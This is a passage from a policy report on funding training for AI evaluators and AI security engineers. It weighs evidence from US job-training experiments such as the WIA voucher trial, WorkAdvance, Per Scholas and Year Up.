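The programme's effect on the Army is harder to judge. A placement rate would mean little, since the trainees already had Army jobs and were heading for posts at the center. A more useful measure would compare graduates with the people the center would otherwise have hired or transferred. Supervisors' opinions would help, but Savelka and colleagues left most of those results, and any study of graduates' careers and performance, for later papers. They don't report a completion rate either. They put each year's intake at 15 to 25, which would mean at least 60 people over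 four years, so some groups must have been smaller or a few people dropped out.

Even so, the programme is a useful benchmark for training in AI oversight. Its students were full-time, and their employer chose them, helped design the course and had jobs waiting for them, yet it still took 32 weeks to train technicians. Some of that time went on tasks that were not in the original job, so 16 weeks may have been enough for the job as the Army first imagined it. But an evaluator who has to judge whether a test of an advanced model is meaningful needs more skill than a technician. A part-time course of a few weeks would have to start with people who already had most of the skills.

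### The course that sets out to train evaluators

The International Programme on AI Evaluation was meant for graduate students, researchers and professionals. It consisted of 150 hours over five months in early 2026, mostly online, with a final week in Valencia. Fellows studied how to measure what models can do, how to attack them to find faults, and how governments regulate them. They finished by designing and presenting their own evaluation study.

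Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded the programme in full, according to *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation* (Mason-Williams, 2026). It looks like a public course because the Valencian Graduate School and Research Network of Artificial Intelligence sponsors it and awards the diploma. Mason-Williams, who was one of the fellows, explains that the programme's founders wanted to relieve a shortage of evaluation experts at AI safety institutes and research labs.

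More than 600 people applied for the 40 places. Free tuition, travel and accommodation probably attracted some who were only mildly interested, but 15 applicants for every place still suggest that people want to enter the field. This is further evidence that the shortage is of experienced people.

The organisers had so many applicants to choose from that the fellows' later careers will look impressive whatever the course did for them. Mason-Williams was already a PhD student studying the properties of AI systems, and the work he presented in Valencia came from a collaboration with Microsoft Research. He writes that the programme changed how he judges whether an evaluation measures what it is meant to, and there is no reason to doubt him. But he might well have gone on to evaluate AI systems without it. The organisers could learn a lot about the course's effect by checking how many of the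 strongest applicants they turned away are working as evaluators in two years' time.

### American grants

In the United States, most of the public money goes to universities and colleges, and much of it pays for cybersecurity training with some AI added. University at Buffalo's *UB trains future AI, cybersecurity and advanced manufacturing workforce* (2026) describes two typical grants from the National Science Foundation. One pays $450,000 for 30 undergraduates to do summer research over three years, or $15,000 each. The students use AI to verify people's identities, for example from finger veins or brainwaves, which is far from testing whether an AI model is dangerous. The other pays $500,000, or about $9,300 a student, to teach 54 people to design, deploy and govern AI agents in factories. This is much closer to AI security engineering, although graduates will know more about securing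 a robot than about protecting an advanced model's weights.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, awarded nine grants for cyber-security training in September 2026. *Grants Awarded to Develop Cyber Workforce* (Hale, 2026) lists sums that total about $1.7 million. The grants are meant to help fill local jobs and can pay for anything from high-school teaching to internships and boot camps. They might increase the number of ordinary security staff who could become AI security engineers, but that would take years.

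Universities are also adding AI security courses on their own initiative. Geller (2026) reports in *As frontier models go rogue, colleges beef up AI cybersecurity education* that student interest is surging, though in November he found that AI security courses were still less common than ordinary cybersecurity courses. The federal government recruits staff more directly through CyberAICorps, which pays for a degree in return for government service.

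### What Britain's October plan pays for

On 24 October 2026, Britain announced a large package of AI spending, including another £120 million for the AI Security Institute to spend on testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The announcement mentions "new routes to training and skills", but links them to chip design in Edinburgh and a new AI centre in Manchester. Of the allocations listed in EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026), only £18 million for a chip design academy is plainly meant for teaching, and none is earmarked for training evaluators or auditors.

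The institute will presumably spend some of its £120 million on new staff, who will learn on the job, so the plan may produce evaluators without funding any courses. Earlier in October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) promised further details on support for AI verification, meaning checks on what companies claim about their systems. The government also wants a recognised profession of AI assurance, the independent checking of AI systems. The plans in *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* include a code of ethics, a skills framework that might lead to professional certification, and an £11 million innovation fund. A respected certificate would help employers who now have to test every applicant themselves, but somebody would still have to teach the skills it certifies.

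The UK government launched a £200 million fund in June to help businesses learn about and adopt AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026).

### Why the public might pay

The usual economic argument for subsidising training is that firms spend too little on teaching skills that workers can take elsewhere. Suppose an AI auditing firm spends £10,000 on training an engineer, which makes her worth £6,000 a year more to any such firm. If she stays for three years at her old salary, the firm comes out £8,000 ahead. But a rival can offer her most of that £6,000 to move, and the firm must then raise her pay or lose her. Either way, it doesn't get its money back, so it prefers to hire people someone else has trained. If every firm does the same, too few people learn the work.

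The economist Gary Becker, who developed the theory in the 1960s, saw that this need not justify a subsidy. The engineer gets the pay rise, so she has a reason to cover the cost herself, through fees or a lower salary while she learns. The case for public money therefore depends on what stops her. She may have no savings and be unable to borrow. In AI auditing, a cautious person might also reasonably wait because the jobs depend on new laws and voluntary promises, and AI models are taking over parts of the work.

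It is less clear how well the argument fits AI Skills Boost. DSIT cites research that links AI skills to about 8% higher pay within the same occupation. If the training causes that difference, workers and their employers already have a good reason to pay for it, and public money should go to people who can't afford it or don't know that it exists. If people who acquire AI skills would have earned more anyway, the training is worth less than it appears. The Learning and Work Institute, a British research organisation, takes a more favourable view of subsidy. *Building an AI-ready workforce* (Grant, 2026) presents the institute's finding that British workers lack the skills to make the most of AI. *AI skills investment could boost the UK economy by £80 billion* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the institute's call for a tax credit for employers who train their staff.

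Subsidies can also pay for training that firms would have provided anyway. England approved an apprenticeship in AI and automation in December 2025, and 500 people had started it by the end of April. Of these, 86% had already worked for their employer for more than a year, according to the official answer in UK Parliament's *Apprentices* (2026). These existing employees didn't displace other workers, and some may have learned things their employer would not have taught them. But nobody knows how many would have had similar training without the scheme.

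The case for public funding is stronger for training in AI oversight, because most of the benefits of oversight go to people who don't pay for it. If an evaluator discovers that a model can break into hospital networks, patients are safer, but the company that made the model may lose sales. Without government support, the market will fund too little evaluation, and too few people will train for it. Teaching someone to write better emails with AI has no comparable benefit for other people.

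However, this is a reason for the public to pay for evaluation, and courses are only one way to do that. If governments fund well-paid posts or require audits, people have a reason to train themselves, and private donors already help them. Coefficient Giving paid for Valencia, and private money covers most of the cost of ARENA and MATS, which run AI safety bootcamps and research fellowships. A government that funded the same places might only save the donors money. It would add more by paying for the time of experienced evaluators, which is probably what limits the number of places. The Valencia fellows learned from staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, Epoch AI, Apollo Research and Google DeepMind, all of whom had models to test.

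## General job training in the United States

Most of what economists know about publicly funded training comes from programmes for people who have lost a job or earn very little. The United States has run such programmes on a large scale since the 1960s and has twice tested its main one by assigning applicants by lottery. The trainees are more likely to become truck drivers or nursing assistants than AI evaluators, but researchers have followed tens of thousands of applicants for up to three years, which nobody has done for an AI course.

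### From job-search help to a training voucher

Congress created the present system with the Workforce Investment Act of 1998 (WIA). The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) replaced it in 2014 but kept most of its design. Both laws fund an Adult programme, which anyone aged 18 or over can join, and a Dislocated Worker programme, mainly for people who have lost their jobs in layoffs. Local boards run the two programmes through offices called American Job Centers.

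Under WIA, help came in stages. Anybody could use a centre's computers and job listings, with a little help from staff. People who still had no job could get what the law called intensive services, mostly counselling. *Expand Funding for Employment Counseling at American Job Centers*, by Mathematica, which evaluated the programmes, describes counsellors who assess job seekers' skills, suggest suitable jobs, review résumés and hold mock interviews. If counselling did not lead to work, job seekers could ask for a voucher for a course on an approved list. Staff do not offer a voucher if a scholarship or federal student grant would cover the course.

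WIOA merged the first two stages, but local offices had never followed the order strictly. *Does Federally Funded Job Training Work?* (Andersson, Holzer and colleagues, 2024) reports that some states trained almost everyone who registered, while elsewhere a counsellor might send someone straight to a course.

In *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, Jacobs and Canedy (2026) put the number of people in the two programmes at about 500,000 a year. Around 200,000 of them receive small vouchers, averaging $2,500 each and costing $500 million in total. Voucher holders choose from more than 75,000 courses without comparable figures on past students' results. Most buy a short occupational course, typically at a community college. Only 2% of the training in 2023–24 involved an apprenticeship.

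### The national experiments

The first of the two lotteries was the JTPA experiment, run under the law before WIA. The Heritage Foundation (2017), a conservative think tank, dates it to the late 1980s and early 1990s. Adults who were offered a place earned modestly more than the control group, but young men who were offered one did not. The training centres had volunteered to take part, so the results might not hold elsewhere in the country.

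The Department of Labor wanted a national answer for WIA. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2018) describes how the firm drew 30 local areas at random from 487 and ended up with 28, two of them replacements. Between November 2011 and April 2013, staff there enrolled more than 35,000 people who qualified for counselling. About 77% of them had no more than a high-school education, and a quarter had not worked in the previous five years. A lottery then decided what each person could get from the programmes during the next 15 months:

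| Group | Services on offer | Took any training within 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | Job-search help, counselling and training vouchers | 50% |
| Counselling | Job-search help and counselling | 41% |
| Basic | Job-search help only | 34% |

The last column includes all training, whoever paid for it. Many people without access to vouchers paid for a course themselves or found other funding.

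#### Counselling

The difference in earnings between the counselling group and the basic group shows the effect of access to counselling. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (McConnell, Fortson and colleagues, 2016) found that access had raised earnings by about $600 a quarter, or 17%, after 15 months. After 30 months, people in the counselling group reported having earned $7,100, or 20%, more in total than the basic group. A federal earnings database covering 36 months showed a gain of only $3,300, or 7%.

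Both figures are statistically significant. The surveys covered more kinds of work, including self-employment, but relied on memory and missed people who didn't reply. The database covered everyone in the study, so the smaller figure is safer to rely on. Even that gain is striking, because the counselling group received on average only 27 more minutes of one-to-one help than the basic group. The counselling group also attended more workshops and took more skills assessments, and its members who trained were more likely to choose a vocational course and to gain a credential. Mathematica thinks counsellors may have steered them towards better courses.

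*The effects of employment counseling on labor market outcomes*, a review by CLEAR, the Labor Department's evidence clearinghouse, gives a high rating for causal evidence to a 2021 article on this comparison of 4,361 people. The rating does not rule out displacement, which explained nearly all of the apparent gain in the French counselling trial.

#### Access to training money

Mathematica estimated the effect of the vouchers by comparing the full-access group with the counselling group, and found no significant difference in employment or earnings at any point in the 30 months. The full-access group tended to earn less during the first five quarters, when more of its members were studying, and then caught up. According to the surveys, it earned about $3,700 less than the counselling group over the whole period, but this difference could be due to chance. Mathematica concluded that by the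 end of the 30 months the vouchers had cost trainees and taxpayers more than they had returned.

Mathematica calls this evidence inconclusive because vouchers raised the share of people who trained by only 9 percentage points. If training had raised the pay of those extra trainees by $1,000 a quarter, the average for the full-access group would have risen by $90 a quarter. Counselling raised earnings by about $275 a quarter in the federal database, and even that was statistically significant in only a few individual quarters. The experiment could easily have missed a large benefit to the people who trained because of a voucher.

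Wilson (2019) made a similar point in *Understanding the New Evaluation of WIA*, written for the National Skills Coalition, a group that campaigns for training. He argued that the evaluation reaches no conclusion either way about skills training. That is fair as a claim about what a course does for the person who takes it, but the experiment is more informative about whether a government should offer vouchers. In the first 15 months, 31% of the full-access group trained with WIA money, yet full access raised total training over 30 months by only 9 points, so perhaps two-thirds of the publicly funded trainees would have trained anyway (deadweight). The true share may be somewhat lower, since people in the counselling group could have postponed a course until the 15-month restriction ended.

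Courses and jobs were also poorly matched. About one in five trainees in the full-access group left a course before finishing it. Of those who trained for a specific occupation, only 41% found a job in it.

Gains could still have appeared after the study ended, but Mathematica thought this unlikely. The typical trainee had finished within about eight months, and by the start of the second year the groups were enrolling in training at similar rates. Mastri and Rotz (2018), in *Adult and Dislocated Worker Program Impact Estimates with IRS Data*, reanalyzed the experiment using tax records, mainly to check how much the choice of earnings data affects the estimates.

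### Workers in jobs exposed to AI

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) studied whether training helps people whose old jobs consisted largely of tasks that AI could do. Their Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, is the most relevant recent comparison without a lottery.

The researchers began with records of more than 1.6 million periods of training under WIA and WIOA that ended between 2012 and 2023. Only 22% had complete occupation codes, and the researchers also required earnings in each of the three quarters before and after training, which left 108,215 matched cases. They scored each occupation by how suitable its tasks were for machine learning and called those above the median highly exposed. Customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks were common in the highly exposed half, while movers and packagers were common in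 the other half.

Next, the researchers paired each trainee with someone who had received only job-search help. Both people had to have left the programmes in the same year and come from the same broad occupation, with similar AI exposure. Within those limits, the researchers chose the closest match by age, sex, race, education, benefit receipt, location and a few other traits.

After training, trainees from highly exposed jobs earned about $1,470 a quarter more than their matches, a gain of roughly 14%. Their gain was about 25% smaller than that of trainees from less exposed jobs. Trainees aiming for a highly exposed job gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than the average for trainees from exposed jobs. Gains in all groups came mostly from the latest years, when employers were short of staff. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a training certificate helps more when firms have to hire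 people they would normally pass over.

In the later version, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, Hyman and colleagues add data for 2024 and put more emphasis on the change over time. Gains for trainees from highly exposed jobs rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Another wording of the abstract, which gives the sample as 1.9 million periods of training, has them rising from $900 to $2,900. Gains for trainees from less exposed jobs were high throughout, whereas the Federal Reserve version found that these gains also came mostly from recent years. The explanation also changed, from a shortage of workers to moves into less exposed occupations and, to a smaller extent, courses that teach skills useful alongside AI.

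The two explanations are compatible, since a shortage of workers makes it easier to change occupation. But the gain from training roughly tripled within a few years, so the 25% gap in the first version averages very different periods and is a poor forecast for any particular year. In both versions, people from exposed jobs gained mostly by moving away from work that AI could do.

#### Whether matching is enough

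A caseworker has to agree to pay for training, and the job seeker has to want it. Both decisions depend on factors that records rarely include, such as motivation or a realistic plan. Andersson and colleagues argue that past earnings can serve as a proxy for much of this information, because motivated and able people tend to do consistently well at work.

One study compared people who trained under the Workforce Investment Act (WIA) with people who received only its other services, using a sample of more than 76,000 people who registered in two states between 1999 and 2005. Once people were matched on two years of earnings, adding a third year or details of their last employer hardly changed the results, but adding the local office where they registered did. Training raised employment and earnings over the next three years for people in the Adult programme. For dislocated workers, the effect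 was negative throughout in one state, and in the other it was negative at first and slightly positive later.

For dislocated workers in the second state, the raw average earnings after training are misleading. Trainees earned about $900 a quarter more than the others three years after registering, but they had already earned about $970 a quarter more three years before registering, so their lead had not grown.

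By this standard, the matching in the AI study is rather weak. Hyman and colleagues had only three quarters of earlier earnings, which is too short to tell a temporary dip from a long spell of low pay, and they used the distance between states in place of local labour markets. They did not match on earnings, but trainees and their matches still had similar earnings before training, which is reassuring. However, trainees would often have had counselling too, which may account for some of the gain. In the WIA experiment, the estimated value of access to counselling was between $275 and $710 a quarter, depending on the data.

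A gain of nearly $6,000 a year from a $2,500 voucher also looks suspiciously large, but the experiment does not rule it out. If each extra trainee had gained $1,470 a quarter, the full-access group's average would have risen by only about $130.

Jacobs and Canedy are more pessimistic about the same system. They analysed about 23 million completed periods of participation, most without training, since only about 5% of participants receive any. They built an index from −1 to 1 that combines changes in pay with changes in how routine a person's work is. The median was 0.01, which means almost no change. Among people with adequate records, 45% returned to the same industry and 27% to the same occupation. The index leaves out people who were still unemployed, so actual outcomes are probably worse. But it has no comparison group, and someone who returned to their old job at their old pay may have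 received good help.

People who trained with an employer, especially apprentices, had the best results. But employers choose their apprentices, so selection could explain some of that.

### Effects that take two years to appear

Many countries have evaluated similar programmes. Card, Kluve and Weber (2015), in *What Works?*, collected 857 estimates from 207 studies, about half of them of training and the rest of job-search help, subsidised jobs and mixed programmes. In the studies that measured employment, the effects were larger the longer researchers waited:

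| Time since the programme ended | Average effect on employment | Median effect on employment | Share of all estimates significantly positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| About one year | 1.6 points | 1.0 point | 40% |
| About two years | 5.4 points | 3.0 points | 52% |
| About three years | 8.7 points | 4.9 points | 61% |

For comparison, American men with a two-year college degree had an employment rate about 10 percentage points higher than men who had only finished high school.

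The delay occurs because people on a course spend less time looking for work. They start behind people who kept looking, and any benefit from their new skills has to make up that difference first. Job-search programmes don't have this delay, but their effects don't grow much.

The table exaggerates the growth in effects because it compares different studies at one year and at three. When Card and colleagues followed the same programmes over time, effects rose between the first and second years, mainly for training, and on average did not rise after that. In unadjusted averages, effects in randomised experiments started larger than those in other studies and shrank over time, while effects in the other studies grew. Many of the experiments tested job-search help rather than training, which could account for the difference, and after adjusting for such factors Card and colleagues found similar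 average results from both kinds of study. Still, the evidence that the benefits of training appear late comes mostly from non-randomised studies.

Only 57 of the estimates are from the United States, compared with 253 from Germany. Card and colleagues finished collecting studies in 2014, and most of the programmes date from the 1990s and early 2000s. They found that programmes tend to work better in recessions, the opposite of the pattern Hyman and colleagues saw in recent American training. The number of job openings in AI oversight probably matters more for a course in that field than the national unemployment rate.

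### Highly skilled technical jobs

None of these effect sizes is a sound basis for a forecast about AI evaluators. An effect on employment means little for a security engineer who already has a job, and a $2,500 course for someone who has been out of work for a year is not comparable to advanced training for a graduate. Karen Ni, one of Hyman's co-authors, warned in Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025) that the findings apply to displaced workers on lower incomes and do not mean everyone should join a training programme.

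"AI-exposed" describes work that AI could do, including a cashier's, and has little to do with building or checking AI systems. Hyman and colleagues ranked occupations by how well their former workers moved into better-paid and more AI-exposed jobs. Computing and mathematics came near the top, along with law, but a high rank does not mean that workers moved into technical jobs. Most of the legal workers had been paralegals, whose typical new jobs included insurance claims clerk.

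Some of the behaviour behind the results probably carries over to AI safety training. People who want to train often find a way to do it without public money, and engineers should be more likely to do so than the long-term unemployed, since they have more savings and, in AI safety, private funders willing to pay. A free government course could therefore fill every place and still give a larger share of them to people who would have trained anyway than the WIA vouchers did.

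Time spent studying also costs more when the student is well paid. An engineer on $150,000 a year who takes sixteen weeks of unpaid leave gives up about $46,000, which would be many times the price of a typical short course. Part-time study or paid leave would reduce that cost. If training takes two years to show benefits, a government that surveys its graduates after six months will judge the course too early. But some of what the course taught would be out of date after two years, because at METR's latest pace, the length of task that AI models can complete would double six or seven times in that period.

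The counselling result suggests an experiment that would cost a government much less than a course. Someone who knows which testing institutes and auditors are hiring could spend an hour with each of several hundred experienced security engineers and help the suitable ones apply. It is unknown whether this would work as well for them as it did for unemployed Americans.

In the WIA experiment, only 41% of trainees found work in the occupation they had trained for. This is the experiment's most worrying result for oversight, which gains nothing from trainees who end up in unrelated work. Mathematica thought that WIA courses often did not match local employers' needs, and pointed to better results from training that employers in a single industry had helped to design.

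## Training built around one industry's employers

Mathematica was referring to sectoral training, in which a provider picks an industry that is short of workers, finds out what its employers need and trains people for those jobs. American community organisations developed the approach from the late 1980s, mostly for people on low incomes without degrees. In trials that assigned places by lottery, a few of these programmes raised pay by more than almost any other American training. One of them, Per Scholas in New York, trains people for information technology (IT) jobs in 15 weeks, so it is a useful comparison for short courses in AI security.

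### How the model works

Four providers adopted a common version of the model, called WorkAdvance, in 2011. MDRC, a research organisation that runs trials of social programmes, helped to develop it. As Hendra, Greenberg and colleagues (2016) explain in *Encouraging Evidence on a Sector-Focused Advancement Strategy*, the provider first screens applicants. It may test their reading and maths, check for drug use or convictions that would bar them from the job, and see who turns up for interviews. Those who pass get coaching in how to find a job and behave at work, then train for a certificate that the industry's employers recognise. Staff use their contacts to place trainees in jobs, then stay in touch to sort out problems, suggest the next step up and find new work for anyone who is laid off.

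In this kind of training, the provider chooses the occupation and changes the course when employers' needs change, whereas voucher holders pick their own courses. The provider also turns most applicants away. According to MDRC's *Meeting the Needs of Workers and Employers*, about one in five WorkAdvance applicants were eligible and qualified.

### Results over eleven years

The table shows how being offered a place affected yearly earnings, with years counted from the date of the lottery. People in the control groups could look for training elsewhere.

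| Programme | People in the trial | Cost per person | Year 2 | Year 3 | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance, all four providers | 2,564 | $5,200–$6,700 | +14% | +12% | +12% in 2018, five to seven years on |
| Project QUEST | 410 | $10,501 | Small loss | Small gain, could be chance | +21% in year 6, +18% in year 9, +15% in year 11 |
| Year Up | More than 2,500 | $23,135 | +39% | +41% | +34% in year 5 |

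Most of these figures come from *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021). The costs are not strictly comparable, because Year Up's is net of the cost of services the control group used, while Project QUEST's, from Roder and Elliott's *Escalating Gains* (2018), leaves out what the colleges spent on teaching.

Project QUEST, in San Antonio, helps people through full-time community college courses, lasting one to three years, for health jobs such as nursing. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that funds long follow-ups of randomised trials, reports that 88% of Project QUEST's participants were women and that they had earned an average of $13,323 in the year before the trial. Trainees earned slightly less than the control group for two years because most were still studying, and the gains did not become clear until the fourth year, so an evaluation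 that stopped after two years would have missed them.

Year Up takes people aged 18 to 24 who have finished high school. They spend six months in class and six months as interns, often at large companies, in IT, business or finance. Eighteen months after a lottery for places, 46% of those offered one had a job paying at least $15 an hour, against 15% of the control group. Within five years, the benefits to society came to $38,484 a person, well above the cost. Arnold Ventures' *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025) reports that Year Up's gains lasted seven years. Arnold Ventures explains elsewhere that the funding is private, with about 40% from nonprofit funders and 60% from the companies that take interns, which gives those companies a reason to care about the quality of the training.

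The average effect of WorkAdvance combines very different results from its four providers. Schaberg and Greenberg (2020) found in *Long-Term Effects of a Sectoral Advancement Strategy* that in 2018 people offered a place at Per Scholas earned $6,281 more than the control group, a gain of almost 20%. Gains at the other three providers ranged from $787 to $2,849, and each could have been due to chance. Kanengiser and Schaberg (2022) found in *Employment and Earnings Effects of the WorkAdvance Demonstration After Seven Years* that by year 7 Per Scholas was still the only provider with a clear effect on average pay, though two of the others had raised the share of people earning at least $40,000.

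### Fifteen weeks of IT training

Per Scholas has been tested in two trials that assigned places by lottery, both in the Bronx. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025) describes both in detail. Arnold Ventures paid for the later follow-ups of the second trial.

The first trial covered 443 adults who had finished high school and could read and do maths at the level of a 15- or 16-year-old. Per Scholas knew local employers through its work recycling old computers, and they advised it on what to teach. Trainees studied 30 to 35 hours a week for the A+ certificate, which covers repairing computers and finding faults in networks, and 78% of those offered a place finished. In the second year, people offered a place reported earning $19,343, 32% more than the control group's $14,680. Over the full two years, including the weeks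 of study, the gain was 15%, which could have been due to chance.

For the second trial, part of WorkAdvance, Per Scholas broadened the training and gave graduates more help with their careers. The trial enrolled 690 people between 2011 and 2013. Of those offered a place, 54% gained a relevant certificate, compared with 8% of the control group. In a survey about two years after the lottery, 60% of those offered a place had their current or latest job in IT, compared with 18% of the control group. In years 2 and 3, those offered a place earned an average of $4,877 (31%) a year more than the control group. The course cost $5,754 a person, or about $8,000 at 2025 prices. After subtracting the cost of the control group's training elsewhere, the net cost was $4,459, and the program led to gains of $28,661 over five years.

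The latest follow-up runs to year 10:

| Year after the lottery | Average pay, offered a place | Average pay, control group | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $40,928 | $35,806 | $5,123 (14%) |
| 8 | $41,039 | $35,573 | $5,466 (15%) |
| 9 | $41,561 | $39,075 | $2,486 (6%) |
| 10 | $44,765 | $42,794 | $1,971 (5%) |

The gains in years 9 and 10 could be due to chance. Over the whole decade, people offered a place earned about $42,000 (16%) more than the control group.

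It is unclear whether the effect has worn off. Arnold Ventures points out that people's earnings spread out as they get older, which makes each year's estimate less precise. Based on the published figures, the true effect in year 10 could be anything from a loss of about $3,600 to a gain of about $7,600, so it might still be as large as in year 8. But the gap closed because the control group's pay rose by 20% in two years, while the pay of those offered a place rose by 9%. Some of the control group had probably learned similar skills at work by then. Years 9 and 10 also fell between mid-2019 and mid-2023, when the pandemic disrupted hiring.

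For a course in a field that changes as fast as AI security, a gain that lasted eight years would be ample.

### Better jobs more than extra work

The trainees gained mainly because they got into better-paid jobs. Katz and colleagues found that in years 2 and 3, WorkAdvance raised earnings by 13% but the number of quarters with any pay by only 5%. Over the two years, that is about $3,900 more in earnings and 0.25 more quarters with pay. If extra employment explained the whole gain, trainees would have had to earn almost $16,000 per added quarter, nearly three times the control group's average of about $5,800 per quarter worked.

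In the two-year survey, at least half of the earnings gain at each provider came from higher hourly pay, and the rest came from longer hours. After that, employment explained less of the gain. At Per Scholas, 81% of those offered a place worked at some point in year 3, compared with 75% of the control group. From year 5 the two groups' employment rates were nearly equal, but the pay gap remained.

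Katz and colleagues also looked up the average pay in each person's occupation. WorkAdvance moved people into occupations that paid $4,789 a year more on average, and Per Scholas into occupations that paid about $12,600 more. Its trainees' most common IT jobs were computer support, which paid around $49,000 on average, and network administration, around $63,000. St. Nicks Alliance in Brooklyn trained people in pest control and hazardous waste removal. It got more people into that industry, but the industry paid them little more than they could earn elsewhere, and their earnings hardly changed in the first three years.

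Katz and colleagues think employers had not trained these people themselves largely because they feared losing trained staff to rivals. If so, the gains should last, because that fear does not go away. If the programmes had only met a temporary shortage of some skill, the gains should shrink as other people learned it. In 2021 the long follow-ups supported the first explanation. The gains at Per Scholas have since shrunk, which makes the second more plausible for IT, where the skills in demand change quickly, though not as quickly as in AI evaluation.

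### Screening, certificates and contacts

Strict screening would make any provider's placement rate look better. It cannot explain the effects in these trials, because the lottery came after the screening and the control group had passed the same tests. But it does limit whom the results apply to. Nobody has shown that the same training would help the four in five applicants whom the providers turned away, and Katz and colleagues call this an open question.

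Per Scholas also rejects overqualified applicants because it expects they could easily find a job without its help. This reduces deadweight. The evaluation course in Valencia, by contrast, accepted at least one person who was already doing research on AI systems. If its organisers copied Per Scholas, they would pick people who were able enough to finish but unlikely to become evaluators on their own. Their graduates' careers would look less impressive, but the course would probably achieve more.

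A certificate does not raise pay by itself. All four WorkAdvance providers raised the share of people with a certificate in the target industry by at least 25 percentage points, including St. Nicks Alliance, where pay did not rise in the early years. Of the programmes that Katz and colleagues compared, Year Up raised this share the least, by 21 points, but had the largest effect on pay. A certificate that many employers accept may still make gains last longer. Katz and colleagues cite a trial in Uganda in which gains lasted longer after certified vocational training than after equally long training inside a single firm.

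The effect of the training is harder to separate from that of the help with finding a job. Two of the WorkAdvance providers, in Tulsa and Ohio, at first tried to place about half their participants in jobs without training them. They were disappointed with the results and from late 2012 trained almost everyone first. In Tulsa, the estimated effect on yearly pay went from a loss of $923 for early joiners to a gain of $2,633 for late joiners. In Ohio, it went from a gain of $625 to one of $2,142. Katz and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that the training matters, though neither change is statistically clear. The providers may instead have got better with practice, since St. Nicks Alliance trained people first throughout and its estimate still improved by about $3,300, nearly as much as Tulsa's.

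The parts of the training probably work together, though no trial has tested each one separately. A support technician with a certificate but no contacts may never get an interview, and an employer will stop trusting a provider if the people it sends cannot do the work. MDRC found that participants and employers seemed to value lessons in workplace behavior as much as the technical ones.

The trials also did not test for displacement, because each compared individuals within the same labour market. Katz and colleagues argue that displacement should be lower in industries short of workers, and that anyone who loses out on a fairly good job can probably find another. This is plausible, and the French counselling trial found more displacement where jobs were scarce.

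### Copies that did less well

WorkAdvance was an attempt to repeat earlier successes. Hendra and colleagues found that results closely followed how much experience a provider had and how far employers' demands shaped its services. Per Scholas had trained people for IT since 1998. The other providers needed a lot of outside help, and some parts of the model took more than a year to get going.

The US Department of Labor applied similar ideas more widely through two sets of grants, TechHire and the Strengthening Working Families Initiative, which funded 53 programmes. The training lasted from three months to two years and aimed at jobs in high-tech industries. Evaluators chose five programmes and, between April 2018 and January 2020, used a lottery to decide which of 952 people were offered a place. *Three-Year Impacts of the TechHire and Strengthening Working Families Initiative Grant Programs*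 (Vermette, Schaberg and Gasper, 2024) reports that the training had no effect. In year 3, about 76% of those offered a place worked at some point, against 80% of the control group, and both groups earned around $22,000.

Gasper, Baier and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the TechHire and Strengthening Working Families Initiative Grant Programs*, also found no effect after two years. They suspected this was because the programmes struggled to involve employers and find openings, and did not much increase the share of people who completed training. The pandemic did not seem to be responsible, because pay and employment fell and recovered in both groups.

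Katz and colleagues list five other trials that reported after the early successes. A manufacturing programme in Illinois raised earnings by 28% in its second year. Four healthcare programmes had no detectable effect on earnings after three years. One of these, at a college in Arizona, may still show gains later because it involved long degree courses like Project QUEST's. The other three did little to increase the number of people who got training, and they aimed at lower-paid jobs.

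Only one of these six newer trials found a gain in pay, so a new programme will probably raise pay by less than the 30% or 40% found for the best-known ones. The two Per Scholas trials don't show whether its success depends on its staff and city, but a trial outside New York is under way. Straight Talk on Evidence, which reviews trials of social programmes, called for a second test of Project QUEST for the same reason.

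The weak healthcare results are a particular concern for AI courses, because people turned away from a government course can often learn the same things elsewhere.

### Does AI evaluation meet the conditions?

Per Scholas trains people to keep computers running, and most sizeable organisations in New York need someone to do that. If one stops hiring, Per Scholas staff can call another. Probably dozens of organisations worldwide employ AI evaluators. That is a guess, but even if there are three times as many, two or three hiring freezes could leave a class without jobs. On the other hand, one person could get to know every employer in so small a field.

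Close ties to employers also create a problem in AI auditing that help-desk training doesn't have, because some of the organisations that know most about testing advanced models are the companies that auditors are supposed to check. If those companies shaped the syllabus, the course might teach auditors to look only for problems the companies already look for, and students would be hoping to work for them. Government institutes and independent auditors would be better placed to set the requirements, if they can spare the staff.

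The weakest point of this approach for AI oversight is the supply of jobs for beginners. Per Scholas graduates could start in computer support and move up, while AI oversight is mainly short of experienced people. A 15-week course can teach the right material and still fail if nobody hires people with 15 weeks of training. A government could adapt Year Up's internship by paying testing institutes and auditors to take trainees for six months after the classroom part, with a job at the end for those who do well. The main constraint would be senior evaluators' time, so classes would have to be small.

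AI safety courses also have no agreed standard to teach to. The A+ certificate gave Per Scholas a syllabus and employers a quick way to judge applicants. Britain's planned skills framework for AI assurance might one day do the same for evaluators.

AI security engineering comes closer to meeting the conditions. Much of the work is ordinary computer security, which has many employers, established certificates and a career ladder that people can join from IT support. A provider could build a syllabus on the standard EN 304 223, which sets out what a secure AI system needs. Per Scholas used 450 to 525 hours to prepare people for their first IT job, about three times as long as the Valencia course. In the same time, a provider might teach AI security to network administrators with a few years' experience, if it had first found employers who wanted to hire them.

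## What a short certificate is worth

Colleges and professional bodies sell many certificates without the screening, coaching and employer contacts that Per Scholas provided with its training. A certificate can raise its holder's pay because the course taught something useful, or because passing shows employers an ability the holder already had, which economists call signalling.

### Skill and signal

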